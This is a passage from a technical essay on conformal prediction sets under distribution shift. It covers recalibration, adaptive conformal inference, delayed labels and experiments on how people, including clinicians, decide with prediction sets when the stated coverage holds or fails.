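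The input martingale needs no labels, and neither do Liu and colleagues' experiments, which monitor scores such as a classifier's confidence. An alarm from either is a good reason to order an audit but a poor reason to change the threshold, since the strength of the detected shift had almost no relation to the loss of coverage in Lee's order records. If the alarm comes from tracked misses, the hospital should stop quoting 90% and collect labels for a new threshold, though it still won't know the cause or which patients are affected. When few labels have come in, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that coverage has held.

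When labels are scarce, a deployer can use another model's predictions as provisional labels and correct their bias with the few true labels. Suppose the sets miss 12% of the provisional labels on a large batch of unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, they miss 18% of the true labels and 11% of the provisional ones. The corrected estimate of the miss rate is 12% + (18% − 11%) = 19%. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on classification errors in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. As noise in the images increased, the true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The monitor that combined true and provisional labels raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor with only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without true labels never raised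 one.

That saves about 40 labels, at a rather lenient setting that allowed a 25% risk of a false alarm. On questions put to a language model, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and step 450 with the strongest, so the saving depends on how good the provisional labels are.

### Recalibrating on the new population

To repair coverage, the hospital can repeat split conformal prediction with its own labelled patients. The proof then applies to its own population, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The 100 audited patients can serve as the calibration set, which makes the new threshold the 91st smallest of their scores. Since 82 of those scores lie at or below the old threshold, the new threshold is the ninth score above the old one. The hospital needs fresh labels for the next audit, because coverage measured on the patients used to set the threshold is 91%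 by construction.

As with any calibration at 90% nominal coverage, the hospital needs at least nine labels before a set can exclude anything. With nine, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores, which gives 90% coverage on average but very unreliably. The Beta distribution mentioned earlier shows how unreliable it is, and its derivation is short. As before, F(s) is the share of true answers that score at or below s, here in the new population. For independent cases without ties, F of each calibration score is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, so coverage is the k-th smallest of n such random numbers. For it to lie near u, k − 1 of the numbers must fall below u, one near it, and n − k above it. The density is therefore

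n! / ((k − 1)! (n − k)!) × uᵏ⁻¹ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1). When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, its standard deviation is

√(α(1 − α) / (n + 2)).

| Labels from the new population | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 49 | 4.2 points | 12% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 6% |
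| 499 | 1.3 points | under 0.1% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | under 0.1% |

A hospital that wants to be 95% sure that its own coverage is at least 90% can choose a higher threshold. With 99 labels, it has to use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which raises average coverage to 95% and makes the sets larger.

Recalibration restores coverage but does not improve the model, so the sets may become too large to be useful. Retraining can improve the model but may not restore coverage. When Lee retrained the models for the three worst order-record tasks every quarter, coverage rose by 18.9 points for shipping conditions and 15.5 points for payment terms, but only from 0% to 2.2% for the sales group. These figures come from a single training run per task.

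### Using some of the labels to find the hard cases

Recalibration also leaves coverage uneven. The new threshold may cover too many of the patients the old model classifies well and too few of the rest. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second model, called an audit model. The method requires labelled cases from the target population, so a hospital that has only unlabelled films cannot use it.

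The method trains the audit model on one part of the labelled cases to predict whether the old model's top prediction is correct, then calibrates the threshold on the rest. When there are only two possible labels, the audit model's estimate replaces the old model's probabilities. For example, if the old model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.98 but the audit model estimates a 0.6 chance that this prediction is correct, the probabilities become 0.6 for "tumour" and 0.4 for "no tumour". Another version keeps the old scores but adjusts the threshold according to the audit model's estimate of the old model's reliability.

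Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 200 to 5,000 labels on artificial data and 200 to 2,000 on real images. In one test, which used tissue images for detecting tumours, 90% of the images came from the hospital that had supplied the training data and 10% came from another. Plain recalibration reached 90% coverage overall but covered too few of the cases on which the old model was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of these cases, and their prediction sets were about the same size on average.

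The gain is therefore in who is covered, and it requires labels. If a hospital has 200 labels and uses half for the audit model, it has 100 left to set its threshold, and fewer per group if it sets separate thresholds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to build a good audit model when labels are very scarce. Their tests on real images used populations in which most cases were familiar to the model, so the results show less about a hospital where nearly every patient is unfamiliar to it.

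### Adjusting after every case

If labels keep arriving, the deployer can correct the sets continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working level α(t), which determines the threshold for case t. Let err(t) be 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 if it contains it. The update is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

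where γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working level, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it slightly. With α = 0.1 and a large step of γ = 0.05, each miss subtracts 0.045 and each hit adds 0.005. A short run might look like this:

| Case | α(t) | Result | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | hit | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | miss | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | miss | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | miss | −0.030 |
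| 5 | −0.030 | hit, because the set contains every label | −0.025 |

A negative level means an infinite threshold, so cases 5 to 10 all get every label, until the level is back at 0.

This mechanism gives a guarantee that assumes nothing about the population. A level below 0 has to rise, because a set with every label cannot miss. A level above 1 has to fall, because an empty set always misses. So α(t) stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change over T cases is γ times the sum of α − err(t), and since that change is limited,

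|share of misses in T cases − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

The bound takes many cases to become useful. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005. With a starting value of 0.1, the bound after T cases is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and one point after 18,100. With γ = 0.05, the bound reaches one point after 1,900 cases, but the prediction sets fluctuate more.

Prediction sets may be useless even when their long-run coverage is exactly on target. Suppose the new population is so different that every true answer scores above every calibration score, and the deployer never updates the calibration set. With γ = 0.05 and α(t) at 0, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so the set misses the true answer. This miss lowers α(t) to −0.045, and the next nine sets contain every label, which brings α(t) back to 0 and restarts the cycle. Coverage is exactly 90%, yet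 every set either omits the true answer or includes every label. Gibbs and Candès warn that a large γ can make sets swing between too small and too large, but a smaller γ would not help in this example, because α(t) would still need nine hits to recover from each miss. The deployer can fix this by adding recent labeled cases to the calibration set.

They did so when predicting the volatility of share prices, using the latest 1,250 trading days for calibration. Over two-year windows, coverage differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed. Coverage can still be low in some weeks when the two-year average is near 90%.

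Lee applied the method to the three order-record tasks that had lost the most coverage. Coverage rose by 47.5 points for shipping conditions, 60.0 for payment terms and 71.8 for the sales group. But the sets for the sales group held 74% to 89% of the 459 labels. Only the sets for shipping conditions, which held about 30% of the 45 labels, seemed usable to Lee.

### Labels that arrive late or never

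The update can't account for a miss until the true label arrives, and a diagnosis may take weeks. Suppose labels arrive 30 cases late, γ is 0.005, and every set that omits any label misses the true one. When the level falls below 0, the labels for the last 30 misses still haven't arrived, and they will lower it by another 30 × 0.0045 = 0.135. The system then returns every label for about 300 cases longer than it would have with immediate labels.

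*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) gives a guarantee for a related method when labels arrive up to D rounds late, but the step-size terms in its bounds are multiplied by D. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), which covers systems that receive a label only when they request it, suggests running several copies in turn. With a delay of 30 cases, copy 1 would handle cases 1, 31, 61 and so on, so each copy would have its label before its next case but would learn from only a thirtieth of the data. Neither approach makes old labels relevant again, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) stresses that a late label's value depends on whether it is still informative about the current case. For example, diagnoses from the height of a flu season may be of little use two months later.

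Labels that never arrive are a worse problem if their absence depends on the prediction set. Suppose the hospital orders a confirming test only when the set contains more than one disease. Of 1,000 patients, 300 have such sets, with 95% coverage, and 700 have single-disease sets, with 80% coverage. An audit of the confirmed diagnoses would put coverage at 95%, but true coverage across all patients is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80% = 84.5%. Recalibration and adaptive updates based on these labels would also go wrong, because they would fit the threshold to the 300 tested patients.

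The hospital can correct this by also testing a random 70 of the other 700 and counting each of them ten times. The resulting estimate is right on average, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Weighting cannot help if some kinds of patient have no chance of being tested, or if the doctor's response changes the outcome. For example, if a system predicts death and the warning leads to a treatment that saves the patient, the hospital will record a survivor, and nobody will learn whether the set would have contained the outcome without treatment.

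## How do people decide with a prediction set when its promise holds?

Suppose the district hospital has recalibrated, and its sets again contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients. A doctor who reads "B or C" still has to choose one treatment, so how much the set helps her depends on how she uses it. We need to know how much it helps when the 90% promise holds before we can judge what she loses when it fails.

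### Four ways to use the same set

Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies, using an example with three labels. Before seeing the set, a person gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. The set is then {B, C}. Suppose these are a doctor's beliefs about three diseases, and she has four treatments to choose from. The losses below are invented, and a higher number means more harm.

| Treatment | Loss if A | Loss if B | Loss if C |
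|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Drug for B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Drug for C | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Broad drug | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without the set, she would treat for A, because her expected loss would be 10 × 1/3 + 10 × 1/6 = 5, compared with 6 for the broad drug, 6.7 for B's drug and 7.7 for C's.

She may make her own diagnosis first and use the set only as a check. If the set contained her diagnosis, A, she would go ahead. It doesn't, so she looks at the film again. The strategy doesn't cover what to do if she still thinks it is A. In that case, she gives the drug for A if she trusts herself more than the program.

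If she considers only the set, she drops A and keeps the ratio between her probabilities for B and C, which become 2/3 and 1/3. The drug for B then has an expected loss of 3.3, the drug for C 5.3 and the broad drug 6, so she treats for B.

She could also treat the members of the set as equally likely, which ignores her view that B is twice as probable as C. The expected losses are then 5 for B's drug and 4 for C's, so she treats for C.

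Or she could choose the drug with the smallest worst-case loss within the set. The loss can reach 10 with the drug for B and 8 with the drug for C, but it never exceeds 6 with the broad drug, so she gives that one.

The same patient and the same set have led to four different treatments, and 90% coverage is compatible with all of them. A statistician would tell the doctor to treat the set as evidence and apply Bayes' rule, but the doctor would then need to know how often the program returns {B, C} for patients with each disease. Nominal coverage doesn't provide those rates. Suppose they are 5% for patients with A, 60% for those with B and 30% for those with C. Her probabilities for A, B and C become 9%, 73% and 18%, and the drug for B is best. If the rates for B and C are swapped, her probabilities become 11%, 44% and 44%, and the drug for C is best. The calculation also assumes that her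 evidence and the program's are independent for patients with the same disease, which is doubtful if both come from the same film.

### Why a set leaves the best action open

A risk-neutral user, meaning one who cares only about the average loss, needs to know how probable each answer is. Suppose the program had calibrated probabilities, and gave one patient 0.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, and another patient 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With a minimum probability of 0.15, as in the first worked example, both patients get the set {B, C}. But the drug for B has the lowest expected loss for the first patient, at 4, and the drug for C has the lowest for the second, at 3.4. Because the set doesn't show which answer is more probable, Hullman and colleagues conclude that it doesn't determine a single best action for a risk-neutral user.

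Anyone can work out a prediction set from the model's probabilities and the threshold, but not the reverse. So if the probabilities are calibrated, a risk-neutral person can't make better decisions with the set than with the probabilities. But few models' probabilities are calibrated, so in practice the choice is between a coarse set with a proven guarantee and detailed probabilities that may be wrong.

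There is a reply on behalf of people who are averse to risk. Hullman and colleagues discuss an argument by Kiyani and others (2025), which concerns someone who wants a limit that her losses will exceed in at most 10% of cases. Whenever the set contains the truth, her loss can't be greater than the worst loss her treatment has within the set. The set contains the truth at least 90% of the time, so

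P(loss ≤ worst loss within the set) ≥ 90%.

To make that limit as low as possible, she should follow the worst-case rule and choose the treatment with the best worst case over the prediction set. The set is a natural thing to give her.

I think of this as a justification for a particular kind of user, and its price is easy to see in the example.

If the truth is B or C, one of the two specific drugs has an expected loss of at most 4.4, whatever the odds between B and C. The broad drug's loss is always 6, so a hospital that treats thousands of patients and wants the least total harm should never give these patients the broad drug.

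The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad the uncovered cases can be. Suppose the broad drug were dangerous for patients with A, with a loss of 100 instead of 6. The worst-case rule would still select it, because A is not in the set. If one in ten of these patients had A, the average loss would be 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 100 = 15.4.

### Do sets of varying length help?

It takes experiments to find out which strategies people follow and whether they benefit. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs taken from awkward angles, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to. Each photograph appeared for only 0.22 seconds.

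In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set built with RAPS. To make the comparison fair, Cresswell and colleagues measured how often the three-label lists omitted the correct label on the calibration cases and used that rate as α for the conformal sets. Participants knew the coverage, could choose any label, and saw the correct answer after each response.

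The last two columns of the table give the gain in accuracy from conformal sets, as a multiple of the standard deviation between participants.

| Task | Coverage of the sets | Average set size | Top prediction correct | Gain over no help | Gain over three-label lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.1% | 1.68 | 83.3% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 91.8% | 2.49 | 67.2% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.2% | 1.82 | 91.1% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

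On the emotions task, people with conformal sets got 59.1% right and people with three-label lists got 55.4%. The gain over no help was larger, at roughly nine points if we convert the 1.0 in the table using the spread between participants. The advantage over the lists is less certain because Cresswell and colleagues used one-sided tests. For emotions, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.04 instead of 0.02. But people did better with the sets than with the lists in all three tasks, and on emotions they did so even though the sets contained the correct label slightly less often on the test data (91.8% against 94.4%).

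The sets are shorter than the lists on average and, unlike the lists, show by their length how unsure the model is. The trial can't fully separate the effects of these two differences. People gained most when the set held a single label, which is the model's top prediction together with a sign that the model is confident. Showing the top prediction with a good confidence indicator might have helped just as much.

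Prediction sets did not reliably save time. On the names task, people with conformal sets were clearly faster than both other groups, by 0.9 standard deviations. On the other two tasks, the differences could be due to chance, and on the emotions task, people without help were fastest on average. People given a set still have to read it and compare the options.

### What long sets cost

Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotions task with 50 new participants and a less well-tuned version of RAPS, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels at the same nominal coverage. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. People did about equally well with both versions when the sets were the same size, so the drop may reflect that the second version produced fewer sets with one label, where people did best.

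A better model helps for the same reason. On the objects task, Cresswell and colleagues also tried a weaker model, whose top prediction was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the stronger one. People given conformal sets were much more accurate with the stronger model, because many more of their sets contained only one label. People given three-label lists gained less, because their lists stayed the same length.

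In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) found that prediction sets helped people, but that conformal sets could be too large to be useful. They handed some cases to the person without a set, which kept the sets for the remaining cases smaller.

Their experiment also compared sets with the model's top prediction, which the trial by Cresswell and colleagues did not do. But as Cresswell and colleagues point out, the images were hand-picked for cases where the top prediction was wrong or where the remaining sets were small. Choosing cases where the top prediction fails makes any alternative look good and breaks the exchangeability that coverage depends on, so this test is weak evidence about ordinary use. The ImageNet labelling experiment that also used corrupted photographs did include the top prediction, and people did no better with sets on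 easy images.

The model alone was more accurate than people using its prediction sets on two of the three tasks. On the emotions task, its top prediction was right 67.2% of the time, eight points more often than people who had its sets, and it did better on names too. On objects, people were more accurate than the model even without its sets. A hospital may still want a doctor to decide, for reasons such as responsibility or knowledge the model lacks, but the trial doesn't show that adding a person to the model raises accuracy.

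People given prediction sets tended to do worse than people without them on several kinds of object that the model handled badly, including bandages, batteries and mobile phones. Marginal coverage allows a model to do badly on some classes, and people did not fully correct for this.

### Should people have to stay inside the set?

The participants could ignore the set, but they rarely did. With conformal sets, they chose a label from the set in 95%, 92% and 99% of cases on the three tasks, where the stated coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%. With three-label lists, they chose a listed label slightly more often than the coverage warranted.

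This close match shows that people took the stated percentage seriously, but it does not show that they chose answers outside the set when the set was wrong. Suppose the sets contain the true answer in 92% of 1,000 cases, and a person chooses an answer outside the set in 80 cases. If she can't tell when a set is wrong, about 74 of those 80 sets will contain the true answer, so she will get those 74 cases wrong and can be right in at most the remaining six or so.

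The wording on the screen may also partly explain the match. In the emotions task, participants read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the labels listed. That sounds like a statement about the comment in front of them, but the 92% is an average over all comments.

If people leave the set at the wrong moments, it may be better not to let them. Cresswell and colleagues describe a proposal by Straitouri and others (2023) to confine experts to the set and to choose α so that their accuracy is as high as possible. A confined person's accuracy is

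coverage × share of correct choices when the set contains the truth.

Raising coverage makes the sets larger, which makes people less likely to choose the correct answer when the set contains it. In an invented example, if 95% of sets contain the correct answer and people then choose it 80% of the time, accuracy is 76%. With smaller sets, if coverage falls to 85% but people choose correctly 92% of the time when the answer is there, accuracy is 78%. The best nominal coverage for decisions can therefore be lower than a cautious designer would pick.

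The 2023 proposal included tests on simulated experts. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then compared real people who had to choose from the set with people who could also choose answers outside it, and Hullman and colleagues report that the group restricted to the set did better. This result fits the arithmetic above and applies to sets whose coverage is as stated. Cresswell and colleagues note that the comparison had no group without help, so it doesn't measure how much the sets contributed.

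A larger experiment applies the idea to a series of decisions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 participants play 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. An AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the player could select only tiles whose score, after a small random boost, was within ε of the best. With ε = 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and with ε near 0 usually only the tile the agent scored highest.

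Players who could choose only from the agent's top choice and options it rated nearly as highly scored about 30% higher than players without this help and just over 2% higher than the agent playing alone. The 2% gain is more informative because the agent always takes its top choice, so the gain shows that people improved slightly on that choice. These sets are not conformal and have no coverage guarantee, so the experiment supports using a shortlist more than it supports any particular coverage percentage.

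### What happens to a person's first guess

A set can help in two ways, by confirming a correct guess or by supplying an answer the person had missed. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, turn these into separate requirements for a system in which the person first proposes her own shortlist H and the program then prunes or extends it to a set C. With Y as the true answer, they require

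P(Y not in C, given Y in H) ≤ ε and P(Y in C, given Y not in H) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ordinary coverage combines the cases a person had right with the cases they missed. Suppose a doctor's own shortlist contains the true disease for 80% of patients. One program's prediction sets include the true disease for 97% of those patients and 62% of the rest. Another program's sets include it for 87.5% of those patients and all of the rest. Both have 90% coverage, but the second includes every disease she missed and leaves out the true disease for one in eight of the patients she had right. Which program is better depends on how she reacts when its set disagrees with her shortlist.

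*Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on that. Fifty paid participants each counted shapes in 20 cluttered images. They saw each image for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. An assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then offered its own set. Participants looked again for half a second, revised their range, saw one more set from the assistant, and gave a final answer.

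With one version of the assistant, participants who had the right number in their range dropped it in 35.3% of trials when the assistant's set omitted it, and in 5.1% when the set contained it. With another version, participants who had missed the right number found it in 35.8% of trials when the set contained it, and in 6.4% when it did not. Both differences are large, but they may partly reflect hard images that mislead both people and the assistant, rather than the assistant's influence. The 35.3% is also probably based on fewer than 20 trials, because that version was used in about a third of the 1,000 trials and had a 5% target for omitting a right number that the participant had included.

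Comparing the versions is a fairer test, because participants were assigned to them at random. Participants abandoned correct guesses more often when their assistant was allowed to omit the correct answer more often. They also recovered more of the answers they had missed when their assistant was required to supply more of those answers. With about 17 people per version, this is good evidence that people move towards the set but poor evidence of how far they move.

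### Do paid participants stand in for doctors?

Most of these results come from people recruited online for tasks that need no training, and there is much less evidence from the professions that would use the sets. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers on clinical uses of conformal prediction and observed that most of the work was done without input from practising clinicians. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) still listed randomised trials with radiologists as future work. Such trials are feasible, since Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran a randomised experiment with radiologists that collected 2,020 assessments, though it tested the format of explanations rather than prediction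 sets.

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) reports a trial that comes close to testing how people use prediction sets. Some clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, while for others the model withheld its predictions on some of the patient's possible conditions. For a yes-or-no condition, withholding the prediction amounts to returning a set with both answers. Withholding predictions reduced the harm that inaccurate ones did to the overall accuracy of diagnosis and treatment. But it also changed the balance between clinicians' false positives and false negatives, so clinicians who saw no prediction did not simply decide as they would have without the model.

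Doctors might use prediction sets better or worse than the participants did. A doctor can often rule out members of a long set by examining the patient, which should make long sets less of a hindrance, and she has more knowledge to weigh against a wrong set. But the participants in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues learned the right answer after every case, so they could quickly find out how far to trust the sets, whereas a doctor may wait weeks for a diagnosis or never hear of it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* cites an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* article on the "divergent impacts" of AI explanations on clinicians and lay people in skin diagnosis. Explanations are a different kind of help from prediction sets, but the article is a reason not to assume that the two groups respond alike.

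A doctor who reads "B or C" could also take it for a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases a colleague would consider plausible. The promise about the true label can hold even when a set leaves out a disease that a colleague would have raised, or includes one that no colleague would. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, conformal sets for images of cervical cells matched the experts' set of labels exactly in only about a third of cases, across three types of score and nominal levels from 80% to 95%.

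## What happens to decisions when the stated coverage is false?

Suppose the district hospital goes back to the city's threshold. The screen still shows 90% coverage, but the sets contain the true diagnosis for only 70% of patients. This shortfall harms patients only if a doctor acts differently because of the set, for example by skipping a test or abandoning a correct diagnosis.

Researchers have rarely measured directly how false coverage affects decisions. Apart from the ImageNet labelling experiment with corrupted photographs, nearly all the trials with people used prediction sets that had roughly the stated coverage. Most estimates of the harm from a false figure are therefore calculated from the results of those trials.

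### When people must choose from the set

If people have to pick their answers from the prediction sets, their accuracy can't be higher than the sets' coverage. In Lee's order records, coverage for payment terms fell to 13.7%, so a clerk confined to those sets would have been right at most 13.7% of the time, even if she knew every customer's terms.

A smaller loss can make the system worse than no help. In the earlier invented example, people chose correctly 92% of the time when the answer was in the set. If the same people get 70% right without help, the sets stop being useful once coverage falls below 0.70/0.92, or 76%. This assumes both percentages stay the same in the new population. If the new cases are harder, both may fall, and the break-even point could move either way.

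### Counterfactual harm

A system that raises average accuracy can still make some decisions worse. If, in 100 diagnoses, prediction sets correct 12 wrong ones and make five right ones wrong, accuracy rises by seven percentage points, but five patients are worse off. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls it counterfactual harm when a person who would have been right on her own is wrong with the system. The paper studies people who must choose from the set.

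Nobody can watch the same doctor diagnose the same patient for the first time both with and without a set, so estimating harm requires an assumption. Straitouri and colleagues assume that removing wrong answers from a set that still contains the truth never turns a right choice into a wrong one. Harm then occurs only when the set omits the truth, and

harm rate = P(person right alone, and truth not in the set).

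A hospital can estimate this from its doctors' unaided diagnoses before anyone uses the system. The formula's assumption cannot be tested. Under a weaker assumption that experiments can check, the formula gives only a lower limit. The upper limit adds every case where a doctor working alone is wrong and the set contains the correct diagnosis. Straitouri and colleagues found that the two limits were often far apart.

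They control harm much as conformal prediction controls misses. They choose a threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the permitted harm rate, where k is the number of the n calibration cases that would be harmed. With 99 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, k can be at most four.

In tests of the method on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, every threshold that excluded any labels caused some harm, and the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%. For one network, 194,407 answers were available from 2,751 people who had chosen from such prediction sets, and these showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm.

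The limit on harm is not guaranteed to hold when the population changes. Straitouri and colleagues assume that the calibration cases and the new ones come from one distribution, and they leave shift to future work. By the earlier total-variation argument, the harm rate can exceed its limit by as much as the distance between the old and new populations. That distance now includes differences in the doctors' own answers, so new staff can break the guarantee even if the patients are the same. Suppose the sets omit the correct diagnosis for 10% of patients. If a trainee would have diagnosed 30% of those patients correctly without the sets, the sets cause harm in 3% of all cases. For a specialist who would have diagnosed 60% of them correctly, the harm rate is 6%.

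When people must choose from a prediction set and coverage falls below their own accuracy, they will get some cases wrong that they would have got right alone. For example, suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone must choose from sets with 60% coverage. For at least 20% of all patients, she will be wrong when she would otherwise have been right.

### When people are free to leave the set

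When a doctor can choose a diagnosis outside the set, coverage no longer limits her accuracy. But the set can still lead her to abandon a correct diagnosis, as some participants apparently abandoned correct answers in the shape-counting experiment by Noorani and colleagues.

If the rates from that experiment held in another population, people would drop 35.3% of their correct answers when the set omitted them and 5.1% when it included them. With sets that contain 95% of people's correct answers, people would drop 6.6% of their correct answers overall (0.95 × 5.1% + 0.05 × 35.3%). With sets that contain 70%, they would drop 14.2%. This is a rough guide at best, given the experiment's limits. A doctor might also learn to distrust the program, but only if she finds out which diagnoses were right.

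Noorani and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that is meant to limit how often the program removes a correct answer from the person's shortlist. It uses one threshold for answers on the shortlist and another for the rest, each calibrated on cases where the correct answer was in that group. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which Noorani and colleagues call fragile, partly because people may change their shortlists as they learn how the program behaves. For example, a doctor might start adding long shots to her lists. The model would then give low probabilities to more of the correct answers on them, and the old threshold would remove too many, so the guarantee would fail even though the patients had not changed.

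Their online version adjusts one of the two thresholds after every case. It changes the threshold for shortlisted labels if the shortlist contained the true answer, and the threshold for the other labels if it didn't. It assumes nothing about the population, but it needs the true answer after every case, so late or missing diagnoses cause the same problem as in adaptive conformal inference. When the person and the program exchange sets over several rounds, Noorani and colleagues consider it infeasible to calibrate in advance, because each set the program shows can change what the person proposes next.

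### When the stated miss rate enters the decision

Some decision rules use α directly, so a false coverage figure leads to a wrong calculation. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, start from the weakness of the worst-case rule, which ignores everything outside the set. They ask how large the expected loss of an action could be if all we know is that the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. In the worst case, the most costly answer inside the set has probability 1 − α and the most costly answer outside it has probability α. If the answer outside is the more costly one, this gives

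worst expected loss = L_in + α (L_out − L_in),

where L_in and L_out are the action's largest losses inside and outside the set. If L_out is no larger than L_in, the worst expected loss is simply L_in. The rule is to take the action for which this number is smallest.

Suppose a patient's set lists only harmless conditions. Sending her home costs nothing if the set is right and 20 if she has a serious condition that the set missed. A further test costs 2 in either case. If every miss is serious, the rule compares 20α with 2:

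| Miss rate | Expected loss of sending home | Loss of testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2 | Send home |
| 10% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 25% | 5 | 2 | Test |

If the screen shows 95% coverage but the sets miss the true condition in 25% of such patients, a doctor who follows the rule will still send these patients home. The hospital then loses an average of 5 per patient when it could have lost 2. Out of 1,000 such patients, the doctor sends home 250 with serious conditions when she expected 50.

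The calculation assumes that an average miss rate holds for this patient. The promised 5% is an average over all patients, including those whose sets list something serious. Suppose 40% of patients get sets with only harmless conditions and all the misses occur among them. Their miss rate is then 5%/0.4 = 12.5%, and the test is the better choice even though the promise is true. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this gap. They derive the rule for coverage that holds at every input, which is generally impossible to guarantee, and then apply it to sets with ordinary marginal coverage because it works well in their experiments.

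In Wang and Dobriban's main experiment, a model sorted chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity, and the possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. With moderate losses, their rule and the worst-case rule performed almost identically on the same conformal sets. When they multiplied the losses for treatment errors on sick patients by ten, their rule had lower losses than the worst-case rule at miss rates of 5% and above. A method that relied only on the model's calibrated probabilities had the lowest average loss in the moderate setting, but it made many more of the worst mistakes.

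The experiment had no shift, but we can use its losses to see when a false α would change the choice. For a set that contains only "normal", the moderate losses are up to 10 for taking no action if the patient is ill and 6 for testing if she is healthy. The rule then selects no action unless the miss rate exceeds 60%, so even a badly wrong figure would often leave the choice unchanged. With the tenfold losses, the switch comes at 6%, so a hospital that was promised 5% and got 7% would be making the wrong choice by this rule.

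The stated coverage can also be false for the chosen action when the action affects the outcome. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) considers a separate set for each possible treatment, showing what might happen under it. Suppose there are two treatments, each set has 90% coverage, and a doctor picks the treatment whose set looks better. A set may look better because it has left out a bad outcome, so the sets she acts on can miss more than 10% of outcomes, and at worst 20%. Zheng and Jin therefore calibrate for the outcome of the treatment the doctor will choose.

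### Short sets and skipped checks

Many people who never do such a calculation will still take a short set as a sign of confidence. In the trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, people gained most from sets with a single label. That is desirable as long as such sets are usually right. After a shift, they may be the most misleading, and readers may not be able to tell from their length that anything is wrong, as with the intervals for new steel sources.

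False coverage is more dangerous if a hospital uses set size to decide which cases get checked. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review of programs that predict which drugs will work against an infection, suggests sending cases with wide uncertainty bounds to a laboratory test or a specialist. In its example, this applies to about 30% of cases, so the other 700 in every 1,000 would presumably go ahead without the extra check. If the program is wrong on 5% of those 700, 35 errors go unchecked. If a shift raises the error rate to 30% without widening the bounds, 210 errors go unchecked, and the laboratory receives no more samples than before.

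Even without a shift, such a filter can miss many errors. The review cites a test in which a conformal method marked 12.5% of cases as uncertain but missed half of the model's errors.

Authors can also read too much into small prediction sets. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports coverage of 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% at nominal levels of 95%, 90% and 80%. The paper rightly notes that these small shortfalls don't prove the method invalid. But it also treats the predominance of single-label sets as confirmation that the uncertainty estimates were reliable. Set size can't confirm that, because a confidently wrong model also produces single-label sets.

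### Misreading the promise

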